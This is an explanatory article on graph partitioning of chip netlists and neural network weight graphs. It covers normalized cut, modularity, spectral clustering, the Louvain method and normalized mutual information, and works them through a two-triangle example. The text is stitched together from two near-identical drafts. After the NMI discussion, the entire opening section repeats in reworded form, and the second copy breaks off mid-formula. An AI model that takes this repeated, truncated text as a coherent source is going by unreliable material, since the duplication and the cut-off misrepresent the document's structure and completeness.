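# Graph partitioning of circuit netlists and modularity clustering of neural network weights

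## Circuits and neural networks as graphs, and how a partition is scored

A graph is a set of nodes joined by connections called edges. Graph partitioning divides the nodes into groups that do not overlap, usually so that most edges run within groups rather than between them. Computer scientists use it to divide work among processors, and chip designers use it to decide which components should sit near each other. Hardware reverse engineers use it to look for undocumented structure in chips whose design files they do not have, and some machine learning researchers use it to look for undocumented structure in the connection strengths of trained neural networks.

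People who analyze circuit netlists and people who analyze neural network weights both start with a large, unlabeled wiring diagram and hope to find modules in it. A module is a piece of a system that does an identifiable job and interacts with the rest through a limited interface. Because the graph doesn't mark modules directly, algorithms look for clusters, which are groups of nodes with strong connections among themselves and weak ones to the outside, in the hope that these match the modules. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) trace several partitioning methods to the assumption that connections are denser inside a module than across its boundary.

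This assumption has a solid basis for a chip, because a designer divided the circuit into modules. Nobody did this for a trained neural network, so researchers must first establish whether modules exist in it, and only then whether graph partitioning can find them.

### From a chip to a graph

A digital chip computes with logic gates, small circuits that take in a few bits and output one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. Gates have no memory, so a chip also needs flip-flops, which each hold one bit and update it when a clock signal ticks. A register is a row of flip-flops that together hold one number. A netlist is a list of these components and the wires that join them.

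Designers usually describe a circuit in code, which they divide into named modules with declared inputs and outputs. A processor, for example, might have one module for multiplication and another for memory access. A synthesis program then translates the code into a netlist of gates.

Someone who wants to inspect a finished chip has to work backward from the hardware to the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues describe how the analyst removes the package, strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, stitches the photographs together, and identifies the gates and wires in them. Some of this work can be avoided if the chip is reprogrammable, because it loads its wiring from a configuration file that the analyst can try to read and decode, or if the analyst works at the factory that makes the chip, which already has the layout. *Hardware Reverse Engineering*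 (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) lists legitimate reasons for the work, such as finding counterfeits or malicious circuitry inserted into a design, and illegitimate ones, such as copying the design.

This work yields a flattened netlist, which lacks the designer's module names and boundaries. Engineers call it a "sea of gates". Fyrbiak and colleagues assume an analyst who has no module hierarchy, no names for gates or signals, and no record of the synthesis settings. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an open-source program for exploring netlists, attributes most of the difficulty to the same missing labels and boundaries.

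Flattening deletes only names and module boundaries. Every gate of the multiplier is still there, so some set of gates is exactly the multiplier. Synthesis can remove more, because the program may merge logic from two modules to save space or time. A merged gate belongs to no single module, so no partition can then match the designer's modules perfectly.

Researchers often avoid this problem by testing on unoptimized netlists, where nothing has been merged across module boundaries. Karadağ and colleagues count this among the field's overly idealized assumptions. In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) told the synthesis program to keep module boundaries, recorded which module each gate came from, and then flattened the netlist while keeping the labels. The correct module for every gate is therefore known, which a fair test needs, but the modules are somewhat easier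 to recover than those in a commercial chip.

*LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) describes the common way to convert a circuit into a graph, which is to turn gates into nodes and wires into edges. This involves some choices, because an ordinary edge joins just two nodes and has no direction. A wire carries a signal from the gate that drives it to one or more receiving gates. If the converter draws one edge from the driver to each receiver, a signal that feeds 500 gates becomes 500 edges. Cai and colleagues also drop the direction, but they keep each gate's number of incoming and outgoing wires as side information.

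Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, found that ignoring edge direction often works better when the aim is to find groups. In a food web, their example, edges have a direction because one species eats another, but to find groups of species one needs to know only which species interact.

The graph also leaves out the physical position of each cell. Chip design software tends to place the cells of one register close together, because short wires are faster and use less power. Xu and Pagliarini recovered registers better when they used the coordinates of the flip-flops along with the wiring. Position alone was not enough, because neighboring registers often touch or overlap.

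### From a neural network to a graph

An artificial neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, each neuron in a layer receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well.

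A weight graph is a graph whose edge strengths come from these trained weights. The construction that most later work starts from is that of Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. For a multilayer perceptron, each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the final outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers have an edge between them, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. A neuron whose weights are all zero drops out. (This happens after pruning, a procedure that sets the smallest weights to zero.)

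One of the networks studied classifies 28 by 28 pixel images into ten classes and has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its graph has 784 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,818 nodes and, before pruning, about 400,000 edges. This is very different from a netlist, where a gate connects to a handful of others and most of the information lies in which wires exist. An unpruned perceptron has every possible edge between adjacent layers, so any structure must lie in the strengths of the edges.

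Convolutional networks, which usually process images, need a different choice of node. Each layer outputs a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. The network computes a new channel by sliding a small filter over the old ones, and the filter has one slice of weights, say three by three, for each old channel. Filan and colleagues make each hidden channel a node and set the strength of the edge between two channels to the L1 norm of the slice that joins them, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. They got essentially the same results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Many convolutional networks also rescale each channel between layers, a step called batch normalization, and the researchers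 include that rescaling in the edge strengths.

Language models mostly use a third design, the transformer. It has ordinary neuron layers and attention heads, which are small units that copy information from one position in a text to another. Each head and each neuron layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it, so heads have no direct connections to each other. Researchers therefore have to construct the edges between heads, for example by measuring how much the directions one head writes overlap with those a later head reads.

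A weight graph throws away a good deal:

- **Signs.** A weight of +3 pushes the next neuron up and a weight of −3 pushes it down, and both become an edge of strength 3.
- **Biases and the nonlinear function.** A neuron with a very negative bias may output zero for every input the network ever meets. Its edges count in full all the same.
- **Data.** Two strongly connected neurons may matter only for inputs that never occur.

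Filan and colleagues state that their measure uses only the learned weights, not the data or the network's activations. Some operations on the weights, such as doubling everything that enters a neuron and halving everything that leaves it, can change the graph without changing the network's behavior.

In a layered network, neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so a cluster that sits entirely within one layer has no internal edges and gets the worst possible score. To score well, a cluster must include neurons from at least two adjacent layers.

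### Scoring a partition

A small example graph has six nodes, *a* to *f*. Nodes *a*, *b* and *c* form a triangle, *d*, *e* and *f* form another, and a single edge from *c* to *d* joins the two. Each of the seven edges has strength 1. The obvious way to divide this graph in two is to cut the edge between the triangles, so that division should get the best score.

The degree of a node is the total strength of the edges that touch it, so *c* and *d* have degree 3 and the other four nodes have degree 2. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees, so each triangle has volume 7. When every edge has strength 1, as here, the volume is the number of edge ends attached to the group's nodes. The cut of a group, cut(X), is the total strength of the edges that leave it, which is 1 for either triangle.

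Minimizing the total cut is not enough to find a useful partition, because putting every node in one group cuts nothing, as Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks*. Even if that is forbidden, the smallest cut often separates a single node from the rest. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) gives this as the reason plain minimum cuts work poorly in practice. For example, if a seventh node were attached to *a* by one edge, separating that node would give the same total cut as separating the triangles.

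The normalized cut, or n-cut, repairs this by dividing each group's cut by its volume:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Lower means better separated. For the two triangles the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286. In the version with a seventh node, separating the triangles gives 1/9 + 1/7, about 0.25, while snipping off the loose node gives 1/1 + 1/15, about 1.07. The tie is gone. (Von Luxburg prints the sum with a factor of one half in front, which Filan and colleagues omit, so a reader who compares n-cuts from different papers should check which version is in use.)

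Filan and colleagues explain the n-cut in terms of probability. Suppose you pick one of the k clusters at random, each with the same chance, then pick one of the edge ends in that cluster, with a chance proportional to the edge's strength, and follow the edge. The probability that it leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. For the triangles that is 1/7, because each triangle has seven edge ends and only one belongs to the joining edge. Since the cluster is picked first, a tiny cluster counts as much as a huge one.

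Each cluster adds a term between 0 and 1, so n-cuts are comparable only when the number of clusters is the same. Filan and colleagues use twelve clusters in their main experiments. If twelve clusters had equal volume and the edges were independent of them, 11/12 of edge ends would lead out of their cluster and the n-cut would be about 11. An n-cut of 7 on such a graph, though much larger than 0.286, means that about 58% of edge ends lead out, compared with 92% by chance.

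The other common score is modularity, written Q. Newman and Girvan introduced it because their algorithm always returned some division into groups, even for a completely random network, and they wanted to know whether the division was any good. The share of edges that fall inside groups will not do by itself, because it reaches its maximum of 1 when everything is in one group. So they subtracted the share one would expect by chance:

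Q = sum over groups of [ in(X)/m − (vol(X)/2m)² ]

Here in(X) is the total edge strength inside group X, and m is the total in the whole graph. The second term is the fraction of edges we would expect inside the group if we cut every edge in half and joined the loose ends at random. For a group with a fraction p of all the ends, this is about p². In the triangles example, each group has 3 of the 7 edges inside it and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.357.

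Q is zero when the groups contain no more edges than expected by chance, and it approaches 1 when there are many well-separated groups. Newman and Girvan found that networks with real community structure typically have values between about 0.3 and 0.7. ("Community" is the usual word for a group in work that maximizes Q.) This range is a risky rule of thumb because searching for the highest Q also finds positive values in random graphs, so careful studies compare the result against a null model, a randomized version of the graph.

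The table scores the natural split and some worse ones.

| Partition of the six nodes | Edges cut | n-cut | n-cut ÷ k | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* / *def* | 1 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.357 |
| *ab* / *cdef* | 2 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.122 |
| *a* / *bcdef* | 2 | 1.167 | 0.583 | −0.041 |
| *abd* / *cef* | 5 | 1.429 | 0.714 | −0.214 |
| six groups of one | 7 | 6.000 | 1.000 | −0.173 |

The split *abd* / *cef* is the natural split with *c* and *d* swapped. The groups have the same sizes and volumes, but five of the seven edges now run between them. Q falls below zero because the groups contain fewer edges than would be expected with random wiring. The splits in the second and third rows both cut two edges, but their n-cuts differ because *a* alone has only two edge ends, and both belong to cut edges.

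When the groups have equal volume, Q = 1 − (n-cut)/k − 1/k, so for a fixed k, the partition with the lower n-cut has the higher Q. The two scores differ in how they compare partitions with different numbers of groups. Putting all six nodes in one group gives an n-cut of zero, the best possible value, but it also gives a Q of zero, which is worse than 0.357. Researchers therefore have to choose k before minimizing n-cut, but they can find k by maximizing Q.

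Newman connects this to an old difference of purpose. Dividing tasks among eight processors requires eight groups whether or not the tasks fall naturally into eight, so an algorithm that returned no division would be useless. When the purpose is to find out if a network has groups, "no good division exists" is a good answer. The question about neural networks is of this second kind. N-cut comes from the first tradition, which is one reason we can learn so little about neural networks from a raw n-cut.

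### Finding a good partition

Six nodes can be split in two in 31 ways, few enough to score by hand, but for the 1,818 nodes of the image classifier, the number of two-way splits has 547 digits. Finding the exact minimum of the n-cut is NP-hard, which in practice means no known method is fast on large graphs. Maximizing Q exactly is also hard. Researchers therefore use approximations, and studies of circuits and neural networks rely mostly on two.

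Spectral clustering begins by relaxing the problem. Instead of putting each node into a group, give each node a number, and ask that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers. The penalty for an assignment f is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's strength times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. This penalty can be written with a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the table of edge strengths and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The assignments with the lowest penalties, relative to their size, are eigenvectors: lists of numbers that the matrix stretches without otherwise changing. The version for the n-cut uses the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L, and von Luxburg sets it out as follows:

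1. Build the table of edge strengths A and compute the degrees D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian.
3. Find its first k eigenvectors, meaning those with the k smallest eigenvalues (the stretching factors).
4. Give each node k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
5. Group the nodes by their coordinates with k-means, a routine that places k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

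The coordinates help because they place nodes from the same cluster close together. If a graph consists of k separate pieces, giving every node in a piece the same number carries no penalty. The first k eigenvectors are therefore constant on each piece, and all the nodes of a piece land on the same point. If a few weak edges join the pieces, the points spread out a little, but k-means can still separate the pieces.

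For the triangles, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it can't distinguish them. The second has eigenvalue 0.205 and gives *a* and *b* the value 1, *c* the value 0.59, *d* the value −0.59, and *e* and *f* the value −1. With k = 2, k-means puts the positive values in one cluster and the negative values in the other, splitting the graph at the joining edge. The values for *c* and *d* are closest to zero, as expected for nodes on the border.

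Von Luxburg stresses that the relaxed solution can be arbitrarily worse than the exact one. Her example, for the unnormalized version of the method, is a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing. With 400 nodes, the best balanced split cuts two edges, while the spectral method splits the ladder lengthwise and cuts a hundred. She attributes the method's popularity mainly to its reduction to standard linear algebra. An n-cut reported in a study of neural networks is therefore an upper limit on the lowest n-cut possible for that graph, because the algorithm may have missed a better partition.

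The second method maximizes Q by greedy merging. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues introduced it at the university of Louvain-la-Neuve in Belgium, in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). According to their retrospective, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (2023), the name "Louvain method" first appeared in an article of September 2009.

The algorithm starts with every node in its own community. It visits the nodes one at a time, calculates how much Q would change if the node moved into each neighbor's community, and makes the best move if that move raises Q. It keeps sweeping through the nodes until no single move helps. Then it collapses each community into one node, adds up the edges between communities, and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when a whole pass changes nothing.

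The arithmetic of each move is easy. MathWorld's *Graph Modularity* gives the change in Q from merging two groups X and Y as

e(X,Y)/m − vol(X)·vol(Y)/(2m²)

where e(X,Y) is the edge strength between them. Start the triangles off in alphabetical order. Node *a* gains 0.102 by joining *b* and 0.082 by joining *c*, so it joins *b*. Node *c* then joins both of them for a gain of 0.163. Node *d* would lose 0.071 by joining that triangle, so it pairs up with *e* instead. But *e* does slightly better with *f* and leaves, and on the next sweep *d* follows it. Both triangles are now complete. The algorithm collapses them into two nodes and considers a merger, which would change Q by 1/7 − 1/2 = −0.357, and so it stops.

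The route depends on the order of the visits, since *d* went to *e* before *e* went to *f*. On larger graphs, the result can depend on it too. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the order made no significant difference to the final Q in their preliminary tests. The partitions themselves may still have differed, because two partitions can have almost the same Q and group many nodes differently. Maximizing Q also tends to merge communities below a certain size, a fault known as the resolution limit.

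The method became famous for its speed, processing a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes. Another test in the same paper gives a better reason to take its output seriously. Blondel and colleagues ran the method on the call records of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company. The graph contained no information about language, but in 35 of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of members spoke the same language. This match with information the algorithm didn't have is much stronger evidence than a high Q. For a neural network, the equivalent information would be what each cluster does.

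### Comparing two partitions

When a correct answer is available, as with a test chip, one wants to know how close a partition comes to it. Counting correctly placed nodes is awkward, because the groups have no fixed names and there may be more groups in one partition than in the other. Most researchers use normalized mutual information, or NMI, which Danon, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, in *Comparing community structure identification*, proposed for testing community detection:

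NMI(A, B) = 2·I(A, B) / (H(A) + H(B))

H(A) is the entropy of partition A, the average number of bits needed to say which group a node belongs to. I(A, B) is the mutual information, the number of those bits saved by knowing the node's group in B. Identical partitions have an NMI of 1 and unrelated partitions have an NMI of 0. The split *ab* / *cdef* has an NMI of 0.48 with the true triangles, and the swapped split *abd* / *cef* has an NMI of 0.08.

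Values in between are hard to interpret. *Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) gives the same formula and notes that little can be said about a particular value, except that higher means more alike. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) also demonstrates a bias, using the extreme case where every node is in its own group. This partition contains no information about the true groups, but its mutual information is at the maximum, because a node's "group" identifies the node and hence its true group. Dividing by the entropies lowers the score, but not to zero. For the two triangles, six groups of one have an NMI of 0.56, higher than the 0.48 of a split with one node out of place.

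The effect grows with the number of true groups. For a chip with 6,400 flip-flops in 200 registers of 32 bits each, an algorithm that left every flip-flop in its own group would have an NMI of about 0.75. Jerdee and colleagues propose a corrected measure that penalizes the extra groups and divides by the entropy of the true partition alone. In their tests, the choice of measure changed which community detection algorithm scored best.

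Xu and Pagliarini grouped the flip-flops of nine test chips into registers and reached an average NMI of 0.95, against 0.86 for an earlier method called DANA on the same chips. The 0.95 average is well above the 0.75 that a do-nothing algorithm would get on my imaginary chip, but some of the individual scores are not.

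## Circuits and neural networks as graphs, and how a partition is scored

Graph partitioning divides the nodes of a network, or graph, into groups that do not overlap, usually so that most connections, or edges, run inside the groups and few run between them. Computer scientists use it to divide work among processors, and chip designers use it to decide which components should sit near each other. Hardware reverse engineers use it to look for undocumented structure in chips whose design files they do not have, and some machine learning researchers look for such structure by partitioning the connection strengths inside trained neural networks.

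Hardware reverse engineers and neural network researchers both start with a large, unlabeled wiring diagram and hope to find modules in it. A module is a piece of a system that does an identifiable job and interacts with the rest through a limited interface. Algorithms can't read modules directly from the graph, but they can find clusters, which are groups of nodes with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest. The hope is that these clusters match the modules. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) trace several partitioning methods to the assumption that connections are denser inside a module than across its boundary.

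This assumption has a solid basis for a chip, because a designer divided the circuit into modules. No one divided a trained neural network this way, so we need to establish whether it has modules before asking whether graph partitioning can find them.

### From a chip to a graph

A digital chip computes with logic gates, small circuits that take in a few bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. Gates have no memory, so a chip stores data in flip-flops, each of which holds one bit and updates it when a clock signal ticks. A register is a row of flip-flops that together hold one number. A netlist lists these components and the wires that join them.

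Designers rarely write netlists themselves. They write code made up of modules, each with a name and declared inputs and outputs. A processor, for example, might have one module for multiplication and another for memory access. A synthesis program then translates the code into gates.

Someone who wants to inspect a finished chip has to work backward from the chip to its circuit. According to Karadağ and colleagues, the analyst removes the package, strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, stitches the photographs together, and identifies the gates and wires in them. Sometimes the analyst can skip these steps. A reprogrammable chip loads its wiring from a configuration file, which the analyst can try to read and decode, and a factory that manufactures a chip already has the layout. In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019)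 list legitimate reasons for the work, such as finding counterfeits or malicious circuitry inserted into a design, and illegitimate ones, such as copying the design.

This labor yields a flattened netlist, which lacks the designer's module names and boundaries. Engineers call it a "sea of gates". Fyrbiak and colleagues assume an analyst who has no module hierarchy, no names for gates or signals, and no record of the synthesis program's settings. Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019) also single out the missing labels and boundaries as the reason the work is so hard. Their paper, *Highway to HAL*, introduced an open-source program for exploring netlists.

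Flattening deletes only names and boundaries, so every gate of the multiplier is still there, and some set of gates is the multiplier. But synthesis can also merge logic from two modules to save space or time. A merged gate doesn't belong to just one module, so no partition can match the designer's modules perfectly.

Researchers often avoid this problem in their tests. Karadağ and colleagues list unoptimized test netlists, with no merging across module boundaries, among the field's overly idealized assumptions. In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) told the synthesis program to keep module boundaries, recorded which module each gate came from, and then flattened the netlist with the labels attached. This gives every gate the known correct answer that a fair test needs, but it also makes the task somewhat easier than it would be on a commercial chip.

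*LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) describes the common practice for converting a circuit to a graph as turning gates into nodes and wires into edges. The conversion involves some choices, because a wire carries a signal in one direction from the gate that drives it to one or more gates that receive it, while an ordinary edge joins just two nodes. If the converter draws one edge from the driver to each receiver, a signal that feeds 500 gates becomes 500 edges. Cai and colleagues also drop the direction, but keep each gate's number of incoming and outgoing wires as side information.

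Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, found that ignoring edge direction often works better when the aim is to find groups. Their example is a food web. Who eats whom has a direction, but to find groups of species you only need to know which species interact.

The graph also omits the physical positions of the components. The cells of one register are often placed close together, because short wires are faster and use less power. Xu and Pagliarini recovered registers better when they used the coordinates of the flip-flops as well as the wiring. Position alone was not enough, because neighboring registers often touch or overlap.

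### From a neural network to a graph

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. A network consists of layers of neurons. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, each neuron in a layer receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well.

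A weight graph is a graph whose edge strengths come from these trained weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, set out a construction for two kinds of image classifier. For a multilayer perceptron, each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the final outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers have an edge between them, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. A neuron whose weights are all zero drops out. (This happens after pruning, a procedure that removes weak connections by setting their weights to zero.)

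One of their networks classifies 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes and has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its graph has 784 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,818 nodes and, before pruning, about 400,000 edges. This is very different from a netlist, where a typical gate connects to a handful of others and most of the information lies in which wires exist. An unpruned perceptron has every possible edge between adjacent layers, so any structure must lie in the strengths of the edges.

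Convolutional networks, which usually process images, need a different choice of node. Each layer outputs a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. The network computes a new channel by sliding a small filter over the old ones, and the filter has one slice, say three by three weights, for each old channel. Filan and colleagues make each hidden channel a node and weight the edge between two channels by the L1 norm of the slice that joins them, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. They got essentially the same results with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Many convolutional networks also rescale each channel between layers, a step called batch normalization, and the researchers include that rescaling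 in the edge weights.

Most language models use a third design, the transformer, which has attention heads as well as ordinary neuron layers. Attention heads are small units that copy information from one position in a text to another. They connect to each other only through the residual stream, a running vector that each head and each neuron layer reads from and adds its result to. Researchers therefore have to construct any edge between two heads, for example by measuring how much the directions that one head writes overlap with those that a later head reads.

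A weight graph leaves out much of what determines a network's behavior. A weight of +3 pushes the next neuron up and a weight of −3 pushes it down, but both become an edge of strength 3. The graph also omits the biases and the nonlinear function, so a neuron with a bias so negative that it outputs zero for every input still has its edges counted in full. Because the graph contains no data, a strong edge may represent a connection that matters only for inputs the network never receives. Filan and colleagues state that their measure depends only on the learned weights, not on the data or the network's activations. Some changes to the weights can even alter the graph without changing the network's behavior, such as doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights.

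In a layered network, neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so a cluster contained in one layer has no internal edges and gets the worst possible score. To score well, a cluster must span at least two adjacent layers.

### Scoring a partition

A small example graph has six nodes, *a* to *f*. Nodes *a*, *b* and *c* form one triangle, *d*, *e* and *f* form another, and a single edge joins *c* to *d*. All seven edges have strength 1. Almost anyone would divide this graph by cutting the edge between *c* and *d*, and a useful score should favor that split.

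The degree of a node is the total strength of the edges that touch it, so *c* and *d* have degree 3 and the other four nodes have degree 2. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees or, equivalently, the number of edge ends in the group. Each triangle has volume 7. The cut of a group, cut(X), is the total strength of the edges that leave it, which is 1 for either triangle.

Minimizing the total cut is not enough to find a good partition, because putting every node in one group cuts nothing, as Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks*. Even if we require at least two groups, the smallest cut often separates a single node from the rest. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) gives this as the reason minimum cuts work poorly in practice. For example, if a seventh node is attached to *a* by one edge, separating that node cuts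 one edge, the same number as separating the triangles.

The normalized cut, or n-cut, repairs this by dividing each group's cut by its volume:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Lower means better separated. For the two triangles the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286. In the version with a seventh node, separating the triangles gives 1/9 + 1/7, about 0.25, while snipping off the loose node gives 1/1 + 1/15, about 1.07. The tie is gone. (Von Luxburg prints the sum with a factor of one half in front, which Filan and colleagues omit, so a reader who compares n-cuts from different papers should check which version is in use.)

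Filan and colleagues explain that the n-cut divided by k, the number of clusters, is the probability that a random step leads out of a cluster. The step starts in one of the k clusters, each chosen with equal chance. It then follows an edge from one of the edge ends in that cluster, chosen with a chance proportional to the edge's strength. For the triangles the probability is 1/7, because each triangle has seven edge ends and only one belongs to the joining edge. Since every cluster is equally likely to be chosen, a tiny cluster affects the result as much as a huge one.

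Each cluster adds a term between 0 and 1, so n-cuts are comparable only when the number of clusters is the same. Filan and colleagues use twelve clusters in their main experiments. If twelve clusters had equal volume and edges were placed without regard to them, about eleven in twelve edge ends would lead to other clusters, and the n-cut would be about 11. An n-cut of 7 on such a graph means that about 58% of edge ends lead to other clusters, compared with 92% by chance, so it shows some clustering even though it is much higher than 0.286.

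The other common score is modularity, written Q. Newman and Girvan introduced it because their algorithms always returned some division into groups, even for a completely random network, and they wanted to know whether the division was any good. The share of edges that fall inside groups will not do by itself, because it reaches its maximum of 1 when everything is in one group. So they subtracted the share one would expect by chance:

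Q = sum over groups of [ in(X)/m − (vol(X)/2m)² ]

Here in(X) is the total edge strength inside the group and m is the total in the whole graph. The second term estimates the fraction of edges that would fall inside the group if we cut every edge in half and joined the loose ends at random. A group with a fraction p of the ends would then contain about p² of the edges. For the triangles, each group has 3 of the 7 edges inside and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.357.

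Q is zero when the groups hold no more edges than expected by chance, and it approaches 1 when there are many well-separated groups. Newman and Girvan found that networks with community structure typically have values between about 0.3 and 0.7. ("Community" is the usual word for a group in work that maximizes Q.) That range is a risky rule of thumb, because a search for the highest Q finds positive values in random graphs too. Careful studies therefore compare against a null model, a randomized version of the graph.

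The table scores the natural split and some worse ones.

| Partition of the six nodes | Edges cut | n-cut | n-cut ÷ k | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* / *def* | 1 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.357 |
| *ab* / *cdef* | 2 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.122 |
| *a* / *bcdef* | 2 | 1.167 | 0.583 | −0.041 |
| *abd* / *cef* | 5 | 1.429 | 0.714 | −0.214 |
| six groups of one | 7 | 6.000 | 1.000 | −0.173 |

Swapping *c* and *d* in the natural split gives *abd* / *cef*. The groups have the same sizes and volumes as before, but five of the seven edges now run between them. Q falls below zero because the groups contain fewer edges than random wiring would give them. The splits *ab* / *cdef* and *a* / *bcdef* both cut two edges, but their n-cuts differ because *a* alone has only two edge ends, and both belong to cut edges.

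For k groups of equal volume, Q = 1 − (n-cut)/k − 1/k, so when k is fixed, the partition with the lower n-cut has the higher Q. The two scores can rank partitions differently when the number of groups varies. Putting all six nodes in one group gives an n-cut of zero, the best possible value, but it also gives a Q of zero, which is worse than 0.357. A researcher who uses n-cut therefore has to choose k in advance, whereas one who uses Q can compare partitions with different numbers of groups and pick the one with the highest score.

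Newman connects this to an old difference in purpose. Someone dividing tasks among eight processors needs eight groups whether or not the tasks fall naturally into eight, so an algorithm that sometimes failed to divide them would be useless. A researcher studying a network, by contrast, wants to find out whether it has groups, so "no good division exists" is an acceptable answer. Research on modules in neural networks needs to allow for that answer, but a raw n-cut does not, because the algorithm returns k clusters for any graph.

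### Finding a good partition

Six nodes can be split into two groups in 31 ways, few enough to score by hand. For the image classifier's 1,818 nodes, the number of such splits has 547 digits. Finding the exact minimum of the n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large graph. Maximizing Q exactly is also hard. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, two of which recur throughout the work on circuits and neural networks.

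Spectral clustering begins by relaxing the problem. Instead of putting each node into a group, give each node a number, and ask that strongly connected nodes get similar numbers. The penalty for an assignment is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's strength times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. A matrix called the graph Laplacian expresses this penalty: L = D − A, where A is the table of edge strengths and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The assignments with the lowest penalties, relative to their size, are eigenvectors, lists of numbers that a matrix stretches without otherwise changing. The version for the n-cut uses the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L, and von Luxburg sets out the equivalent of these steps:

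1. Build the table of edge strengths A and compute the degrees D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian.
3. Find its first k eigenvectors, meaning those with the k smallest eigenvalues (the stretching factors).
4. Give each node k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
5. Group the nodes by their coordinates with k-means, a routine that places k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

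To see why the coordinates help, suppose a graph consists of k separate pieces. Assigning the same number to every node in a piece then adds no penalty, so the first k eigenvectors are constant on each piece, and all the nodes of a piece land on the same point. If a few weak edges join the pieces, the points spread out a little, but k-means can still separate the pieces.

The two-triangle graph is small enough to work out by hand. The first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it doesn't help separate them. The second, with eigenvalue 0.205, is 1 at *a* and *b*, 0.59 at *c*, −0.59 at *d*, and −1 at *e* and *f*. With k = 2, k-means puts the nodes with positive values in one cluster and those with negative values in the other, cutting the edge that joins the triangles. The values at *c* and *d* are closer to zero than the rest, as expected for nodes on the border.

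Von Luxburg stresses that the relaxed solution can be arbitrarily worse than the exact one. Her example for the unnormalized version of the method is a graph shaped like a ladder with some of the rungs missing. With 400 nodes, the ideal split cuts two edges, while the spectral method splits the ladder lengthwise and cuts 100. She says the method is popular mainly because it leads to a standard linear algebra problem that is simple to solve. Because the algorithm may miss a better partition, an n-cut reported in a study of neural networks is an upper limit on the lowest possible n-cut.

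The Louvain method maximizes Q by greedy merging. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues introduced it at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). According to their retrospective, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (2023), the name first appeared in a September 2009 article.

The algorithm starts with every node in its own community. It then visits the nodes one at a time, computes how much Q would change if the node moved into each neighbor's community, and makes the best move if that move raises Q. It repeats this until no single move raises Q. Then it collapses each community into one node, adds up the edges between communities, and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when a whole pass changes nothing.

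The arithmetic of each move is easy. MathWorld's *Graph Modularity* gives the change in Q from merging two groups X and Y as

e(X,Y)/m − vol(X)·vol(Y)/(2m²)

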